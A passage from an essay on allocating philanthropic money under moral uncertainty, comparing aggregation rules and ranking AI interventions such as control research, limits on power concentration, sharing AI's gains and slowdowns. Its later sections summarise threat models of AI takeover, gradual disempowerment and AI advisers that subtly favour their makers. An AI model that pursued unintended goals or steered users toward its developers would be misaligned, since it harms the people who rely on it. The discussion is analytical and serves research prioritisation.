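The only claim that supports a low credence in the neglected views is that credence should follow arguments, and that claim has to be applied to each view separately. Donald's case counts against contractualism but not against prioritarianism or relational equality.

The arguments from high stakes, from Ord's foundations, from the deaths of the worst off and for specialising support only the practical conclusion, which is to fund work on extinction risk. Someone with 90% credence in a view centred on justice could accept all four and fund that work. But if the facts change, or if she refuses to add up tiny benefits across people, she will have to fund something else, and a screen that gave her view almost no credence would not reflect that change.

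Treating justice as a constraint also supports the practical conclusion, but only for projects that respect the constraint. This approach doesn't fit well with a low credence in justice, because a funder who was nearly certain that justice didn't matter would have little reason to turn down an effective project because it was unjust.

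## Scoring these views and combining them with others

A funder who gives justice 20% of her credence still has to score each option on that view, whose holders may not think in amounts of goodness at all. She then has to combine those scores with the scores from other views. A mistake in either step can cancel the effect of including justice.

### Can these views be scored?

Rethink Priorities cautioned that its Moral Parliament Tool may not suit deontologists, who may care more about whether an act is permissible than about how much value it produces. Deontologists might also behave differently from consequentialists in a parliament, for example by refusing to bargain over something they consider a violation of rights.

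In *Moral Parliament Tool for Allocating Healthcare Resources*, a 2025 version of the tool for healthcare budgets, Clatterbuck, Fischer and colleagues make a more serious attempt to include justice. They invent six participants: a utilitarian, a libertarian, a "social engineer" who wants to transform health systems for the sake of future societies, a "rule of rescue" participant who helps whoever is in the most immediate danger, one who stands for capabilities, and one who stands for redress of past inequalities. Each participant has weights on six scales, including priority to the worse off and systemic against incremental change.

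The priority scale divides the population into four groups, from worst off to best off. Experts estimate what share of a project's benefits goes to each group. The first three rows below are weights and the last two are shares.

| | Worst-off 1% | Next 9% | Next 40% | Best-off 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Capabilities | 1 | 1 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Redress | 1 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
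| Antivirals for severe COVID-19 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Research on a better vaccine | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.4 | 0.5 |

If we multiply each weight by its share and add the results, the redress participant gives antivirals 0.80 and vaccine research 0.26. The utilitarian gives them 0.9 and 1, but this difference is probably an error, because the antiviral shares add up to 0.9 instead of 1. On the scale for type of change, the redress participant gives full weight to systemic change and half weight to incremental change. Antivirals count as purely incremental and get 0.5, while vaccine research is half systemic and gets 0.75. So the same participant can have reasons to favour either option, as real people do.

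In one of the paper's three cases, a local government has a grant to fight COVID-19. It can pay for air filters in schools, enforcement of mask mandates, antivirals, vaccine research or a campaign to get more people to take existing vaccines. With one vote for each participant, the money goes to different places depending on how the scores are combined:

| How the six views are combined | Where the money goes |
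|---|---|
| Highest average score | All to vaccine research |
| Points for rank | All to the vaccination campaign |
| Most approvals | Only to vaccine research and the vaccination campaign |
| An equal share of the budget for each view | To several projects, but not to mask mandates |
| Best result for the least satisfied view | Spread very evenly over the projects |

Vaccine research has the highest average score because the utilitarian and the social engineer rate it so highly. The campaign comes first when options are compared by rank, because every participant puts it at least fairly high. The split with the most approvals satisfies only half of the participants.

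These results assume that the last dollar given to a project does as much good as the first. When Rethink Priorities' *A Moral Parliament Tool for Navigating Bioethical Disagreements* instead assumes diminishing returns, choosing the highest average puts only a slight majority of the money into the two vaccine projects. Clatterbuck and colleagues also treat all the projects as equally large, which they call unrealistic but useful for studying moral disagreement. That assumption would not hold in a comparison of extinction risk work with legal aid.

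### What the scores lose

The healthcare parliament shows that a screen can include preferences for helping the worse off and for systemic reform. Its version of redress is less convincing, because none of the six scales records whether anyone has been wronged. Suppose one clinic serves poor people whom hospitals used to turn away because of their race, and another serves equally poor people who have just arrived in the country. If the clinics are otherwise alike, the redress participant has to give them the same score.

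Clatterbuck and colleagues point out that "worse off" could mean historically marginalised, poorest or in the worst health. A scorer who chose the first meaning would capture some of the concern for redress, but the scale would then no longer measure poverty. The scale also measures people's position relative to others, so the worst-off 1% of Norwegians would get the same weight as the worst-off 1% of Malawians, whereas prioritarians care about how well off people are in absolute terms.

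Better data alone would solve some of these problems. A sufficientarian who wants as many people as possible to have enough must know how well off people are before and after a project. If having enough means reaching 49, raising someone from 48 to 49 achieves this and raising someone from 30 to 31 doesn't, but the two gains count the same on the scale if both people belong to the same group. A modeller could fix this by recording the levels.

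Duties are harder to include. The experts score mask mandates at −0.2 for autonomy and 1.2 for general well-being. The libertarian weights these at 1 and 0.2, so mandates score −0.2 + 0.24 = 0.04 for her, compared with 0.36 for the voluntary vaccination campaign. If the mandate project were ten times as large, it would score 0.4 and beat the campaign. But a libertarian who thinks the state has no right to impose masks would still object to the larger project. Clatterbuck and colleagues accept that absolute prohibitions "shouldn't be modeled as simple utility subtractions", and they think other mathematical frameworks could represent deontology better. A simpler remedy is to rule out forbidden projects before scoring the rest.

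A score also leaves out who is entitled to complain, and about whom. Grace, the data worker in Nairobi, has a complaint against the AI company that could lengthen her contracts, but not against a malaria charity that has never bought her work. A modeller could assign longer contracts a higher value when the company is the funder. But whatever weights are chosen, the parliament's score for an allocation is a sum of what its projects achieve, while Scanlon's contractualism requires comparing individual complaints to find the strongest.

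Care ethicists would often decline to give an option a numerical score, but many could say which options are acceptable. Some ways of combining moral views need only that judgment.

The scores would be more credible if people who hold these views helped produce them. Clatterbuck and colleagues cite a 2019 study that modelled people's values in two ways, from their choices between pairs of options and from weights they stated themselves. The models based on choices predicted participants' later preferences better, and participants also preferred those models. Modelling a whole moral outlook this way may be harder than modelling one kind of decision. Clatterbuck and colleagues also suggest asking bioethics experts what a given worldview recommends, to see whether their answers converge. If experts on structural injustice scored the same project very differently, a funder would have little reason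 to trust any of their scores.

### The rules applied to one invented choice

Suppose a funder can pay for research to prevent extinction, legal aid for mistreated workers or malaria nets. She has 40% credence in total utilitarianism, 35% in a justice view and 25% in a view on which only people alive now count. On each view, the lowest-ranked option scores 0.

| | Total utilitarianism (40%) | Justice (35%) | Present people only (25%) |
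|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction research | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Legal aid | 0 | 10 | 6 |
| Malaria nets | 20 | 9 | 10 |

Under My Favourite Theory, she follows the view she finds most credible, so she funds extinction research. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019), in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, object that this rule ignores how much is at stake. Someone with 51% credence that A is slightly better than B, and 49% that A is enormously worse, would have to choose A. The result also depends on how finely she divides her views. If she split total utilitarianism into two versions and gave each 20%, justice would become her favourite and the money would go to legal aid. A screen that divides justice into five views but lists utilitarianism once therefore puts justice at a disadvantage.

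To maximise expected choiceworthiness, she multiplies each view's score for an option by her credence in the view and adds up:

p₁C₁(A) + p₂C₂(A) + … + pₙCₙ(A)

Here C₁(A) is the score that the first view gives option A, and p₁ is her credence in that view. Extinction research gets 40, nets 13.65 and legal aid 5. This rule assumes that a point means the same on every view. If someone multiplied the justice column by 100, legal aid would get the highest total, with 351.5 against 325.5 for nets, even though the justice view's scores would keep the same order and proportions.

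Normalisation is meant to stop the choice of units from deciding the result. To normalise by range, she rescales each view so that its worst option gets 0 and its best gets 1:

(C(A) − lowest score) ÷ (highest score − lowest score)

She then averages by credence as before. Nets come first with 0.645, followed by legal aid with 0.50 and extinction research with 0.40.

To normalise by variance, she divides each view's scores by their standard deviation, the square root of the average squared distance from the view's mean score. Nets win again. MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord argue in *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* that this method most plausibly gives every theory an equal say. A forum post, *comparing utilities*, points out that under the range method people can give their preferences more weight by pushing every score to 0 or 1, a weakness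 that variance corrects. With ten options, someone who gives five a 1 and five a 0 has a standard deviation of 0.5, compared with 0.3 for someone who gives one option a 1 and the rest 0. Dividing by the standard deviation turns each of the first person's 1s into 2 and the second person's single 1 into about 3.3, so pushing many scores to the extremes makes each count for less.

Voting rules need less information. Rethink Priorities' *Metanormative Methods* describes the versions used in the tool. In Borda voting, an option earns a point from each view for every option ranked below it and loses a point for every option ranked above it. Weighted by credence, nets score 0.5, legal aid −0.1 and extinction research −0.4. In approval voting, a view approves of any option at least 80% as good as its ideal, and the option with the most approval wins. Only the utilitarian view approves of extinction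 research, but both of the others approve of nets, which win with 60%. The tool applies the 80% test to ways of dividing the whole budget, so an allocation can win by meeting that threshold on several views.

Ranked-choice voting counts first choices and eliminates the option with the fewest. Nets are eliminated first, with 25%, although no view ranks them last. Their 25% then goes to legal aid, the next choice of the view that ranked nets first, and legal aid beats extinction research by 60 to 40.

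She could also use proportional shares, dividing the budget among the views in proportion to her credence in each and spending each share as that view recommends. Extinction research would then get 40%, legal aid 35% and nets 25%.

Nash bargaining allows the views to make deals. If d is what happens without a deal, the solution is the allocation that maximises the product of everyone's gains:

(C₁(A) − C₁(d)) × (C₂(A) − C₂(d)) × … × (Cₙ(A) − Cₙ(d))

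No view may end up worse off than under d. *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining* (Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant, 2025) uses proportional shares as d. In the invented case, the justice view's money goes to nets instead of legal aid, which that view rates only slightly higher. In exchange, about 6% of the total budget moves from research to nets, out of the utilitarian view's share. Research then gets 34% and nets get 66%, a split that all three views rate above the proportional shares. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt raise each view's gain to the power of the credence in that view, which gives the same percentages here after rounding.

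| Rule | What each view must supply | Result |
|---|---|---|
| My Favourite Theory | Its favourite option | Extinction research |
| Maximising expected choiceworthiness | Scores on a scale shared by all views | Extinction research |
| Normalisation by range or variance | Scores on its own scale | Nets |
| Borda voting | A ranking | Nets |
| Approval voting | A list of acceptable options | Nets |
| Ranked-choice voting | A ranking | Legal aid |
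| Proportional shares | Its preferred use of its share | 40% research, 35% legal aid, 25% nets |
| Nash bargaining | Scores on its own scale | 34% research, 66% nets |

The middle column relates the choice of rule to how hard scoring is. A Kantian or a care ethicist who won't say how much better one option is than another can still take part in approval voting. But approval voting ignores how strongly anyone feels. An option that half the voters find barely acceptable will beat one that only 45% approve of, even if those 45% consider it by far the best.

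A questionable score can also distort the result more under one rule than another. The deal gave up legal aid because someone had scored nets at 9 out of 10 on the justice view. If the right figure were 5, no deal would score better on all three views, and legal aid would keep its 35%. Proportional shares would give legal aid 35% with either score.

### What the Moral Parliament Tool recommends

Rethink Priorities tried several of these rules on its model of the effective altruism community, in which utilitarians hold two thirds of the seats. The delegates could fund nine projects, three each in global health, animal welfare and global catastrophic risks.

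My Favourite Theory strongly favoured the catastrophic-risk projects, because the most common worldviews in the model favour large projects and don't discount benefits to future people. Maximising expected choiceworthiness also favoured very large projects, but it divided the money between AI and shrimp welfare. Shrimp are so numerous that helping them has enormous value under any worldview that gives each one some weight.

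Ranked-choice voting gave all the funding to shrimp welfare. Approval voting funded something for everyone, though surprisingly little for standard global health projects. Proportional shares and Nash bargaining spread funding most widely and behaved very similarly, since the tool rarely finds a deal that suits every party. Such deals are rare because the main groups of effective altruists want to help animals, people alive now or future generations, and each group's favourite project tends to do little for the others' beneficiaries.

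Some of the spreading comes from assuming diminishing returns, but Rethink Priorities found the same general pattern without that assumption. A small bloc that cares about justice can therefore always pay for its own project under proportional shares, but it gets nothing from a funder that maximises expected choiceworthiness unless its scores are large enough to compete with those for shrimp and AI.

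The size of a single project can matter as much as the rule for combining worldviews. Many more worldviews favoured the Cassandra Fund, a hypothetical awareness campaign, once Rethink Priorities multiplied its scale by ten. Scale here means the value a project would create if it succeeded, as judged by someone who cared about all its effects. The fund's default scale is already more than 1,000 times that of the tuberculosis project and more than ten times that of shrimp welfare, but at that scale no worldview ranks it first. It also does badly when a parliament with every worldview equally represented maximises expected choiceworthiness, bargains or votes by approval.

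With the larger scale, the fund became a favourite under the first two of these rules but not under approval voting. The change made no difference under the worldview that counts only people alive now, because the extra value lay in the future. Approval voting counts how many worldviews approve of a project, so a project can't win just by scoring even higher under some of them.

The value of such a project depends on how long the future lasts, how well people live in it, and whether the campaign should get all the credit for a catastrophe that other people helped to prevent. Reasonable people could reach estimates that differ by much more than a factor of ten, so a funder who wants to know whether her moral views affect the result should vary the size of the projects as well as the credences.

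Kaczmarek and colleagues show that multiplying all of one view's scores by ten doesn't change which allocation wins under Nash bargaining, because it multiplies every possible bargaining product by ten. Bargaining doesn't protect against a very large score for a single project, though, because that score changes how the project compares with others on the same view. Rethink Priorities suggests that Nash bargaining also has a problem with comparing scores across theories, but the formula doesn't seem to require any such comparison.

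### Baker's dilemma

*Expected Choiceworthiness and Fanaticism* (2024), by the philosopher Calvin Baker, opens with someone torn between a theory of justice, which tells her to put right injustices in her community, and a theory of welfare, which tells her to reduce existential risk. She can't do both, and the same choice divides critics of existing screens from their defenders.

He uses a smaller example to show how maximising expected choiceworthiness handles conflicts of this kind. Suppose someone has a credence of one third in Kantian ethics and two thirds in utilitarianism, and could tell a lie to avoid a trivial awkwardness. Telling the truth scores 10 under Kantian ethics and 1 under utilitarianism, while lying scores −100 and 2. The expected choiceworthiness is therefore 4 for telling the truth and −32 for lying, so she should tell the truth even though she thinks lying is probably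 right. Most people will find this sensible, because the choice matters far more under Kantian ethics than under utilitarianism, where almost nothing is at stake.

The same reasoning becomes alarming when the stakes are much higher. Suppose the person in Baker's opening case has 99% credence in the theory of justice, on which putting right local injustices is better by 10 points, and 1% in the theory of welfare, on which reducing existential risk is better by a million points. The expected gain is 9.9 from putting right local injustices and 10,000 from reducing existential risk. She should choose the former only if her credence in the theory of welfare is below about 0.001%. Baker calls a rule fanatical if it lets tiny probabilities of enormous stakes dominate decisions.

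Defenders of the rule could borrow a solution from ordinary decision theory, where tiny chances of huge payoffs cause the same problem. One option is to limit how much can be at stake. Baker replies that some moral theories have no such limit. On total utilitarianism, each additional happy person makes the world better by as much as the last. We could construct a different theory with a limit, but as long as the person has any credence in the original theory, the original will dominate.

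Another solution is to ignore theories that we know to be false. We may know that a stranger who promises us a fortune in exchange for our wallet is lying, but Baker doubts that we know longtermism or Kant's absolute prohibitions to be false. He adds that we can imagine an amplified copy of any theory, with the same verdicts for the same reasons, but on which everything matters a thousand times more. It is hard to see what evidence could rule out the copy without also ruling out the original.

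The amplified copies show that swamping doesn't inherently favour utilitarianism. Baker suggests that if contractualism is true, it may be incredibly important to act in ways we can justify to each person. A modeller who gave contractualism large enough numbers could make it dominate the budget. If the modeller treated violating rights as infinitely bad, even a 1% credence in that view would block any project that risked doing so. Modellers find it easier to count future lives than to put a figure on a just labour contract, so the swamping in existing screens favours work to prevent extinction.

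Normalisation would stop any view from gaining influence through large numbers. Baker objects that it also removes differences in stakes that ought to count. He imagines someone with equal credence in Peter Singer's demanding view of what we owe the poor and in Dudeism, a joke religion based on the film *The Big Lebowski*, which advises people to take it easy. Intuitively, she should put much more of her time and money into helping the poor than into bowling. But if both views get equal weight, bowling has as much claim on her as helping the poor. A funder who maximises expected choiceworthiness therefore seems to have to either let high stakes dominate or ignore them.

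The example of Dudeism makes Baker's argument against equal say look stronger than it may be when applied to justice. Dudeists say that nothing matters very much, so giving their view equal say misrepresents it. People who believe in rights or relational equality don't say this. They may think that serious domination is among the worst things that can happen, and deny that its badness can be measured in future lives, however many. Equal say seems a reasonable response to not knowing how the two sets of stakes compare in a conflict like the one in Baker's opening case.

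Normalisation can also make the result depend on which options are listed. Baker notes that MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord tentatively normalise over the options available in the decision at hand, so adding one can change the result. Suppose someone adds a fourth option to the invented choice, a research programme that relies on forced labour. It scores 50 on total utilitarianism, −100 on the justice view and 5 on the view that counts only people alive now. Nobody will choose it, since it comes last after normalisation. But it widens the justice view's range to 110 points, so the 10 points between legal aid and extinction research count for much less than before. Extinction research moves from last place to first, with 0.72 against 0.68 for nets, and it also wins under variance normalisation. Adding the forced-labour option has therefore weakened the view that objects to it most. The funder can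 avoid this by removing forbidden options before she normalises.

### Dividing the money

Proportional shares and the Nash bargain would stay the same if someone added the forced-labour programme. They also limit fanaticism, because a view with 1% credence starts with 1% of the money however high the stakes are on that view. Kaczmarek and colleagues think proportional giving matches a common intuition. They imagine Jane, who is torn between funding deworming pills for distant children and soup kitchens near her home. She has 60% credence in a view on which deworming does five times as much good per dollar as soup kitchens, and 40% in a view on which the reverse is true. Maximising expected choiceworthiness would send her whole fortune to deworming. Kaczmarek and colleagues would have her split it 60 to 40, and they note that some large philanthropists already give away billions in roughly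 this way.

Simple division can waste money when the views have opposite goals. In another of their examples, Jane is equally torn between a view on which she should help people to have more children and one on which fewer children should be born. If she gives half her savings to a fertility charity and half to a contraception charity, the effects cancel out. On both views, buying malaria nets would be better than this split, and Nash bargaining allocates all the money to nets.

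Division is also impossible when a decision is all or nothing, such as whether a legislature ratifies a treaty. Sometimes a partial measure is possible but disastrous. Kaczmarek and colleagues describe two flooding mineshafts, one with giraffes trapped in it and the other with canaries. One view favours saving the giraffes and another favours saving the canaries. There is time to block one shaft, but partly blocking both would kill every animal.

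Moral theories don't really negotiate, so it is also unclear what would happen if the views failed to agree. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt consider several possibilities, such as doing nothing or picking a view at random with a chance equal to its credence. The choice affects the bargain, because a view that would lose little without an agreement can get better terms. They tentatively conclude that bargaining is worse overall than at least one way of maximising expected choiceworthiness, but don't think the matter is clear-cut.

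Baker's complaint about Dudeism also applies to proportional shares, since half the budget would go to bowling. Kaczmarek and colleagues offer a partial answer, in which each view has more influence over the decisions that matter most by its own standards and less over the others. This requires comparing the stakes of several decisions within each view, but not between views. For example, a justice view might lead to better contracts for data workers, while utilitarianism determines the choice between two vaccines.

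The best rule may depend on who is deciding. Rethink Priorities observes that bargaining fairly literally describes a charity whose departments control their own budgets, but is an odd way to picture one person making a decision. In an online discussion with Clatterbuck, Fischer and colleagues, a member of the team said that the choice of rule depended on what kind of community people want to be, and whether democratic ideals should govern its decisions. This gives a foundation with a divided board a good reason to share out its budget, but it gives less guidance to a single donor, who has nobody else to be fair to and wants to know which option is most likely to be right, or least likely to be terribly wrong.

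## How the ranking of AI interventions changes

Even a donor who has nobody else to be fair to must score the interventions before she can use any of these rules. For AI work, she has to estimate what each of the four interventions would achieve and for whom, then evaluate the results under each moral view.

### Technical work against loss of control

Research to keep AI systems under control does best under total utilitarianism, but how well depends on the size of the danger. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts about 24 AI risks in late 2025. On average, the experts gave dangerous AI capabilities a 21.5% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years if nobody takes new precautions, and a 12% chance with cost-effective precautions. For systems that pursue goals their designers didn't intend, the figures were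 about 17% and 9%.

These catastrophes can be much smaller than extinction. A million deaths, $100 billion in losses, or an intangible harm such as a worldwide collapse of democracy was enough to count. In a forecasting tournament that Saeri and colleagues cite, the estimated chance of human extinction from AI this century was roughly 3%. Most of a total utilitarian's score comes from extinction, which is a small part of the risk, so the score can't be calculated from the survey.

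The experts surveyed judged AI users and the wider public highly or extremely vulnerable to nearly every risk, and the companies that supply computing power and data only minimally vulnerable to most. Preventing these harms therefore mostly protects people who don't build AI, which prioritarians may find somewhat encouraging. But "the public" includes shareholders in California as well as farmers in Malawi, so the survey doesn't show that the worst off gain most.

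Someone concerned with unjust structures will be less impressed, because a system that does exactly what its owner wants can still make other people dispensable. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how this could end in catastrophe without a sudden takeover. Labour receives about 60% of US output, and consumer spending equals about 70% of it. Companies have to please people because they need workers and customers, and governments need citizens who can work and pay taxes. If AI does the work more cheaply, companies that keep humans in charge lose to those that don't. Income moves away from workers, and a state funded by taxes on AI profits has little reason to listen to voters. AI companies can then use their wealth to influence laws and public opinion, which speeds up the process.

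Kulveit and colleagues conclude that aligning each system with its designers' intentions is not enough, and they admit that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan to stop the process. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, points out that they assume uninterrupted technological progress. That is a fair reason to doubt the final catastrophe, but the structural complaint doesn't depend on that catastrophe, because Grace, the data worker in Nairobi, could lose her job to a system that does exactly what its designers intended long before AI could run an economy.

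A care ethicist has good reason to want a catastrophe prevented, since it would destroy the relationships she values. But she would find little in AI risk research that responds to what particular people say they need, so she might consider it good without ranking it first.

### Limits on concentrated power

AI could concentrate power by replacing the soldiers and officials on whom rulers depend. It could also do so through economic growth, as *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) explains. If two economies grow at the same constant rate and one is a year ahead, its percentage lead stays the same. If the growth rate keeps rising, the lead widens, even though the follower takes the same path a year later. Suppose the leader's output after *t* years is 1/(10 − *t*) and the follower's is 1/(11 − *t*). The leader starts 10% ahead, is 20% ahead after five years and produces twice as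 much after nine. No economy could follow this curve to the end, where output becomes infinite, but a few years of such growth could create a lasting imbalance.

80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration* adds a third route, in which people lose the ability to understand what is happening and organise against it, for example because they rely on AI advisers that subtly favour the companies that built them. 80,000 Hours counts power concentration among the most pressing problems in the world, though it ranks AI takeover higher. As of September 2025, it knew of a few dozen people working on power concentration and one public round of grants, worth $4 million. Open Philanthropy's reported spending on AI safety, $336 million, is 84 times that amount. Additional private money is available for work on power concentration, so the real gap may be smaller, but a funder who accepts the argument from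 neglectedness should take it seriously here.

Longtermists have their own reason to support such limits. In *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), the research group Forethought argues that many interventions rival existential risk reduction in expected value, even for people who care most about the far future. It divides the effect of an action into two parts:

change in expected value = (P₁ − P₀) × K₀ + P₁ × (K₁ − K₀)

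P is the chance of avoiding existential catastrophe, and K is the expected value of the future if we avoid it. The subscript 0 means without the action and 1 means with it. The first part is the gain from making a catastrophe less likely, and the second is the gain from improving the futures in which we survive.

Forethought gives the example of forming a strong world government, which would cut the risk of extinction from bioterrorism from 1% to 0%. It would also make society more authoritarian and less diverse, reducing the value of the future by 5%. If the future would otherwise be worth 100, the gain from removing the risk is 0.01 × 100 = 1, and the change from making the future less valuable is 1 × (−5) = −5. Overall, forming the government would make things worse by 4.

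The same formula can compare two AI interventions. Suppose the chance of avoiding catastrophe is 90%. Technical work that raises it to 91% is worth 1. Limits on concentrated power that leave the chance unchanged but make the surviving futures 2% better are worth 0.9 × 2 = 1.8. The limits would be worth more than the technical work with any improvement above about 1.1%.

A longtermist could reply that almost every future will be either close to the best possible or close to worthless, in which case we couldn't realistically improve the surviving futures by a few per cent. *Beyond Existential Risk* gives several reasons to doubt this. The value of a stable dictatorship could fall almost anywhere, depending on what the dictator wanted. Different groups might also divide the resources of space, and only some of them would use their share well.

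Another reply is that the effects of anything short of extinction eventually fade. Forethought answers that advanced AI could enforce a constitution indefinitely by copying itself and checking the copies against the original. It thinks some permanent arrangement of this kind is at least as likely this century as extinction. The case for limits on power as a longtermist priority depends heavily on that estimate, which nobody can verify.

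Relational egalitarians object to unaccountable rulers however long the rule lasts, so they don't need the estimate. A Rawlsian would object that such rulers threaten basic liberties, which have priority over income. 80,000 Hours also lists tyranny and a narrower range of values among the harms, along with injustice and disempowerment, which it says some philosophers consider bad in themselves. So justice is part of this influential case for the work, although 80,000 Hours trusts the common-sense objection to handing the future to a few people more than it trusts any of its specific arguments.

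From a structural point of view, it matters which limits a funder supports. A rule against secret loyalties in military AI would not improve Grace's contracts. *Collective Bargaining in the Information Economy Can Address AI-Driven Power Concentration* (2025) is more relevant. It proposes that people bargain as a group over the information they supply, which could give data workers some of the leverage they now lack.

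For prioritarians the benefit is mostly indirect. If Kulveit and colleagues are right about why governments look after their citizens, poor people have a lot to lose when their work stops being needed. The experts in the survey put the chance of catastrophe from power centralisation at 18% without new precautions and 11% with them. Their category also included the unfair distribution of AI's benefits, so a funder can't tell from these figures whether to limit power or share the gains.

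Limits on power can also do harm. A sole developer has no rivals to race against, so breaking up its position could increase the risk of losing control of AI. Government oversight may stop a company from seizing power but make it easier for officials to do so. 80,000 Hours mentions both problems and points to work with less of a trade-off. An audit for hidden objectives in a model can catch those that a person inserted as well as those that arose in training.

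### Sharing AI's gains with the poorest

In *The Case for Globally Beneficial Technology*, Gabriel and Kasirzadeh (2026) claim that everyone is entitled to benefit materially from advanced technology, including people who did nothing to develop it. They introduce the claim with two contrasting cases. In the early 1600s, a family of barber-surgeons in London developed obstetric forceps, which could have saved many mothers and babies, but kept them secret for more than three generations to protect their business. When a Volvo engineer invented the modern seat belt in 1959, the company let other manufacturers use the design without paying royalties.

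They offer five arguments for sharing technology, based on human rights, the good that technology could do, the luck of where people are born, the shared body of knowledge behind every invention, and injustice in the global economy. They don't think any one argument is decisive. Some don't cover everyone, and others apply only to certain technologies. But a sufficientarian, a utilitarian and a theorist of structural injustice could each accept at least one, which makes sharing a good candidate for passing a test of whether an intervention's value is positive or negative.

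The arguments can still recommend transferring different amounts. A claim based on human rights weakens as people's basic needs are met and eventually no longer applies, much as a sufficientarian would expect. A prioritarian would still favour transfers above that point, but with less urgency as the recipients became better off. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh doubt that human rights yet require access to AI for most ordinary uses, though they think this could change.

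They argue that providing technology can have advantages over giving money, and cite the effects of mobile phones on income, education and health in poor countries. A care ethicist would want to ask the recipients which they prefer. The farmer in Malawi may prefer cash to a chatbot, especially if she is among the two billion people without internet access.

The gains from AI are unlikely to reach the worst off by themselves. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) predicts that without redistribution a narrow group, such as the owners of AI laboratories and data centres, will capture most of the extra growth, because most people own no significant capital. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) cites a warning that AI could undermine poor countries' strategy of growing by offering cheap labour. It also points to possible remedies, including taxes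 on computing power, sovereign wealth funds, and windfall clauses, under which a company agrees in advance to share exceptional profits. Taxes and sovereign wealth funds usually benefit the country that sets them up, so a prioritarian would want some way of getting the money across borders.

Kulveit and colleagues describe a future of "relative disempowerment" in which humans live well on public income or returns from capital while AI systems make more and more of the economic decisions. This could look like a success on the usual measures of welfare, but relational egalitarians would ask what people can do if this income stops. Shares in an AI company, or a legal right to part of its revenue, would give people more control than a cash grant.

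Total utilitarians also favour helping the poor, but they count the benefit as small compared with the value of the future lives that extinction would prevent. The gap would narrow if early ownership of AI determined who controlled resources for centuries. That follows from Forethought's reasoning about lasting distributions of power, and it is again a reason to share ownership more than cash.

### When slowing down changes sign

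The three interventions discussed so far count as good on most moral views, even when they rank last. Slowing frontier development is different because it can make some people worse off.

A total utilitarian can accept a very long delay if it lowers existential risk enough. The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued this in 2003. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, instead considers only people alive now and reaches a very different result. He compares developing superintelligence, AI far more capable than humans, to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise prove fatal. In his simplest model, people have 40 years left on average without it. If it goes well, they could live for another 1,400, with the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old. Building it immediately then increases life expectancy as long as the chance *x* that it kills everyone satisfies

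(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

which means any risk below about 97%. The assumed benefit does most of the work here. If success extended the remaining 40 years only to 60, the limit would fall to a third, and someone who gained nothing from AI would have no reason to accept any risk at all.

Delay does harm in this model because about 170,000 people die every day, or 62 million a year, which is just under 0.8% of the world's population. If superintelligence would prevent all those deaths at once, a year's delay would need to cut the risk of killing everyone by about 0.8 percentage points to avoid increasing expected deaths. A slowdown that brings no safety progress would not reach that threshold, but one that gives researchers time to make a dangerous system much safer could easily exceed it.

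When Bostrom adds gradual safety progress to the model, the best delay is usually a few years at most, unless the initial risk is very high. He also expects safety research to go fastest once researchers have the finished system to study. So in many of his scenarios, the best plan is to develop the system quickly and then pause for months or a few years before releasing it. A rule requiring developers to halt at a danger threshold could fit this plan, while a cap on computing power today might not, although both count as slowing development.

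Bostrom then argues that priority to the worse off favours going faster, because people who are poor, old or sick have less to lose from a catastrophe and more to gain from success, and many of them can't wait long. Poor countries have younger populations, but he thinks their people can still expect to die sooner on average. He recognises that one view strongly favours longer delays. It holds that dying before about 70 is a misfortune but living much longer adds little, so the young have most to lose from a failed launch and the old have little to gain from a successful one. He rejects this view because AI might restore old people to full health and give them much to live for.

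A bigger problem is that he sets aside who receives the benefits, except as timing affects it. Who receives them may determine whether a slowdown is good or bad for the poorest. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* reports evidence that poorer countries may face less immediate disruption from automation but have less of the infrastructure they would need to benefit from AI. If AI's gains wouldn't reach the farmer in Malawi, she would lose little from a slowdown and would still be safer.

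In an invented case, the farmer's lifetime well-being is 4 if AI never benefits her, 9 if it does, and 1 if a catastrophe kills her early. A slowdown cuts the chance of catastrophe from 10% to 8%, but any benefits arrive later and raise her well-being only to 8.41. The table shows the expected square root of her well-being.

| | No slowdown | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|
| AI's gains reach her | 2.80 | 2.75 |
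| AI's gains never reach her | 1.90 | 1.92 |

The slowdown is bad for her in the first row and good in the second. It is good overall if the chance that the gains reach her is below about 28%. If we average her well-being without taking the square root, the threshold is about 14%.

In this example, giving priority to the worst off makes the slowdown easier to justify, whereas Bostrom found the opposite. He gives extra weight to people who are badly off in today's world, who are more willing to gamble. Ex post prioritarianism also gives extra weight to the outcome in which the farmer dies young, which is a reason for caution. Finding out which effect is stronger would require modelling both, with realistic figures for what AI would do for the poor.

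It also follows that the more a funder succeeds in sharing the gains from AI, the more the people it helps will lose if AI development later slows down.

The other neglected views also disagree about whether a slowdown would be good or bad. Young's account supports a coordinated slowdown as a way out of a race that nobody can leave on their own. But Bostrom lists ways a pause could backfire, and two of them would worry relational egalitarians in particular. Governments might build a powerful control apparatus to enforce the pause, or exempt their own militaries from it, which could concentrate power and weaken democratic oversight. A care ethicist would judge a slowdown partly by what it offered patients waiting for treatment.

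Bostrom says his analysis doesn't by itself imply any particular policy. His critic Haggstrom nevertheless reads the paper as an argument for accelerating AI, a position he calls abhorrent in present circumstances. A funder who gives substantial weight to the interests of future people, or who doubts that the poor will share in the gains from AI, can't use Bostrom's model to settle whether a slowdown would be good or bad.

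### An invented ranking

It is so uncertain whether a slowdown would do more good than harm that it is easier to start by ranking the other three interventions. These are technical work (A), limits on concentrated power (B) and sharing AI's gains (C). All the scores below are invented, and each view has its own scale.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | 100 | 60 | 2 |
| Prioritarian | 20 | 22 | 25 |
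| Structural | 1 | 9 | 6 |
| Care | 3 | 4 | 8 |

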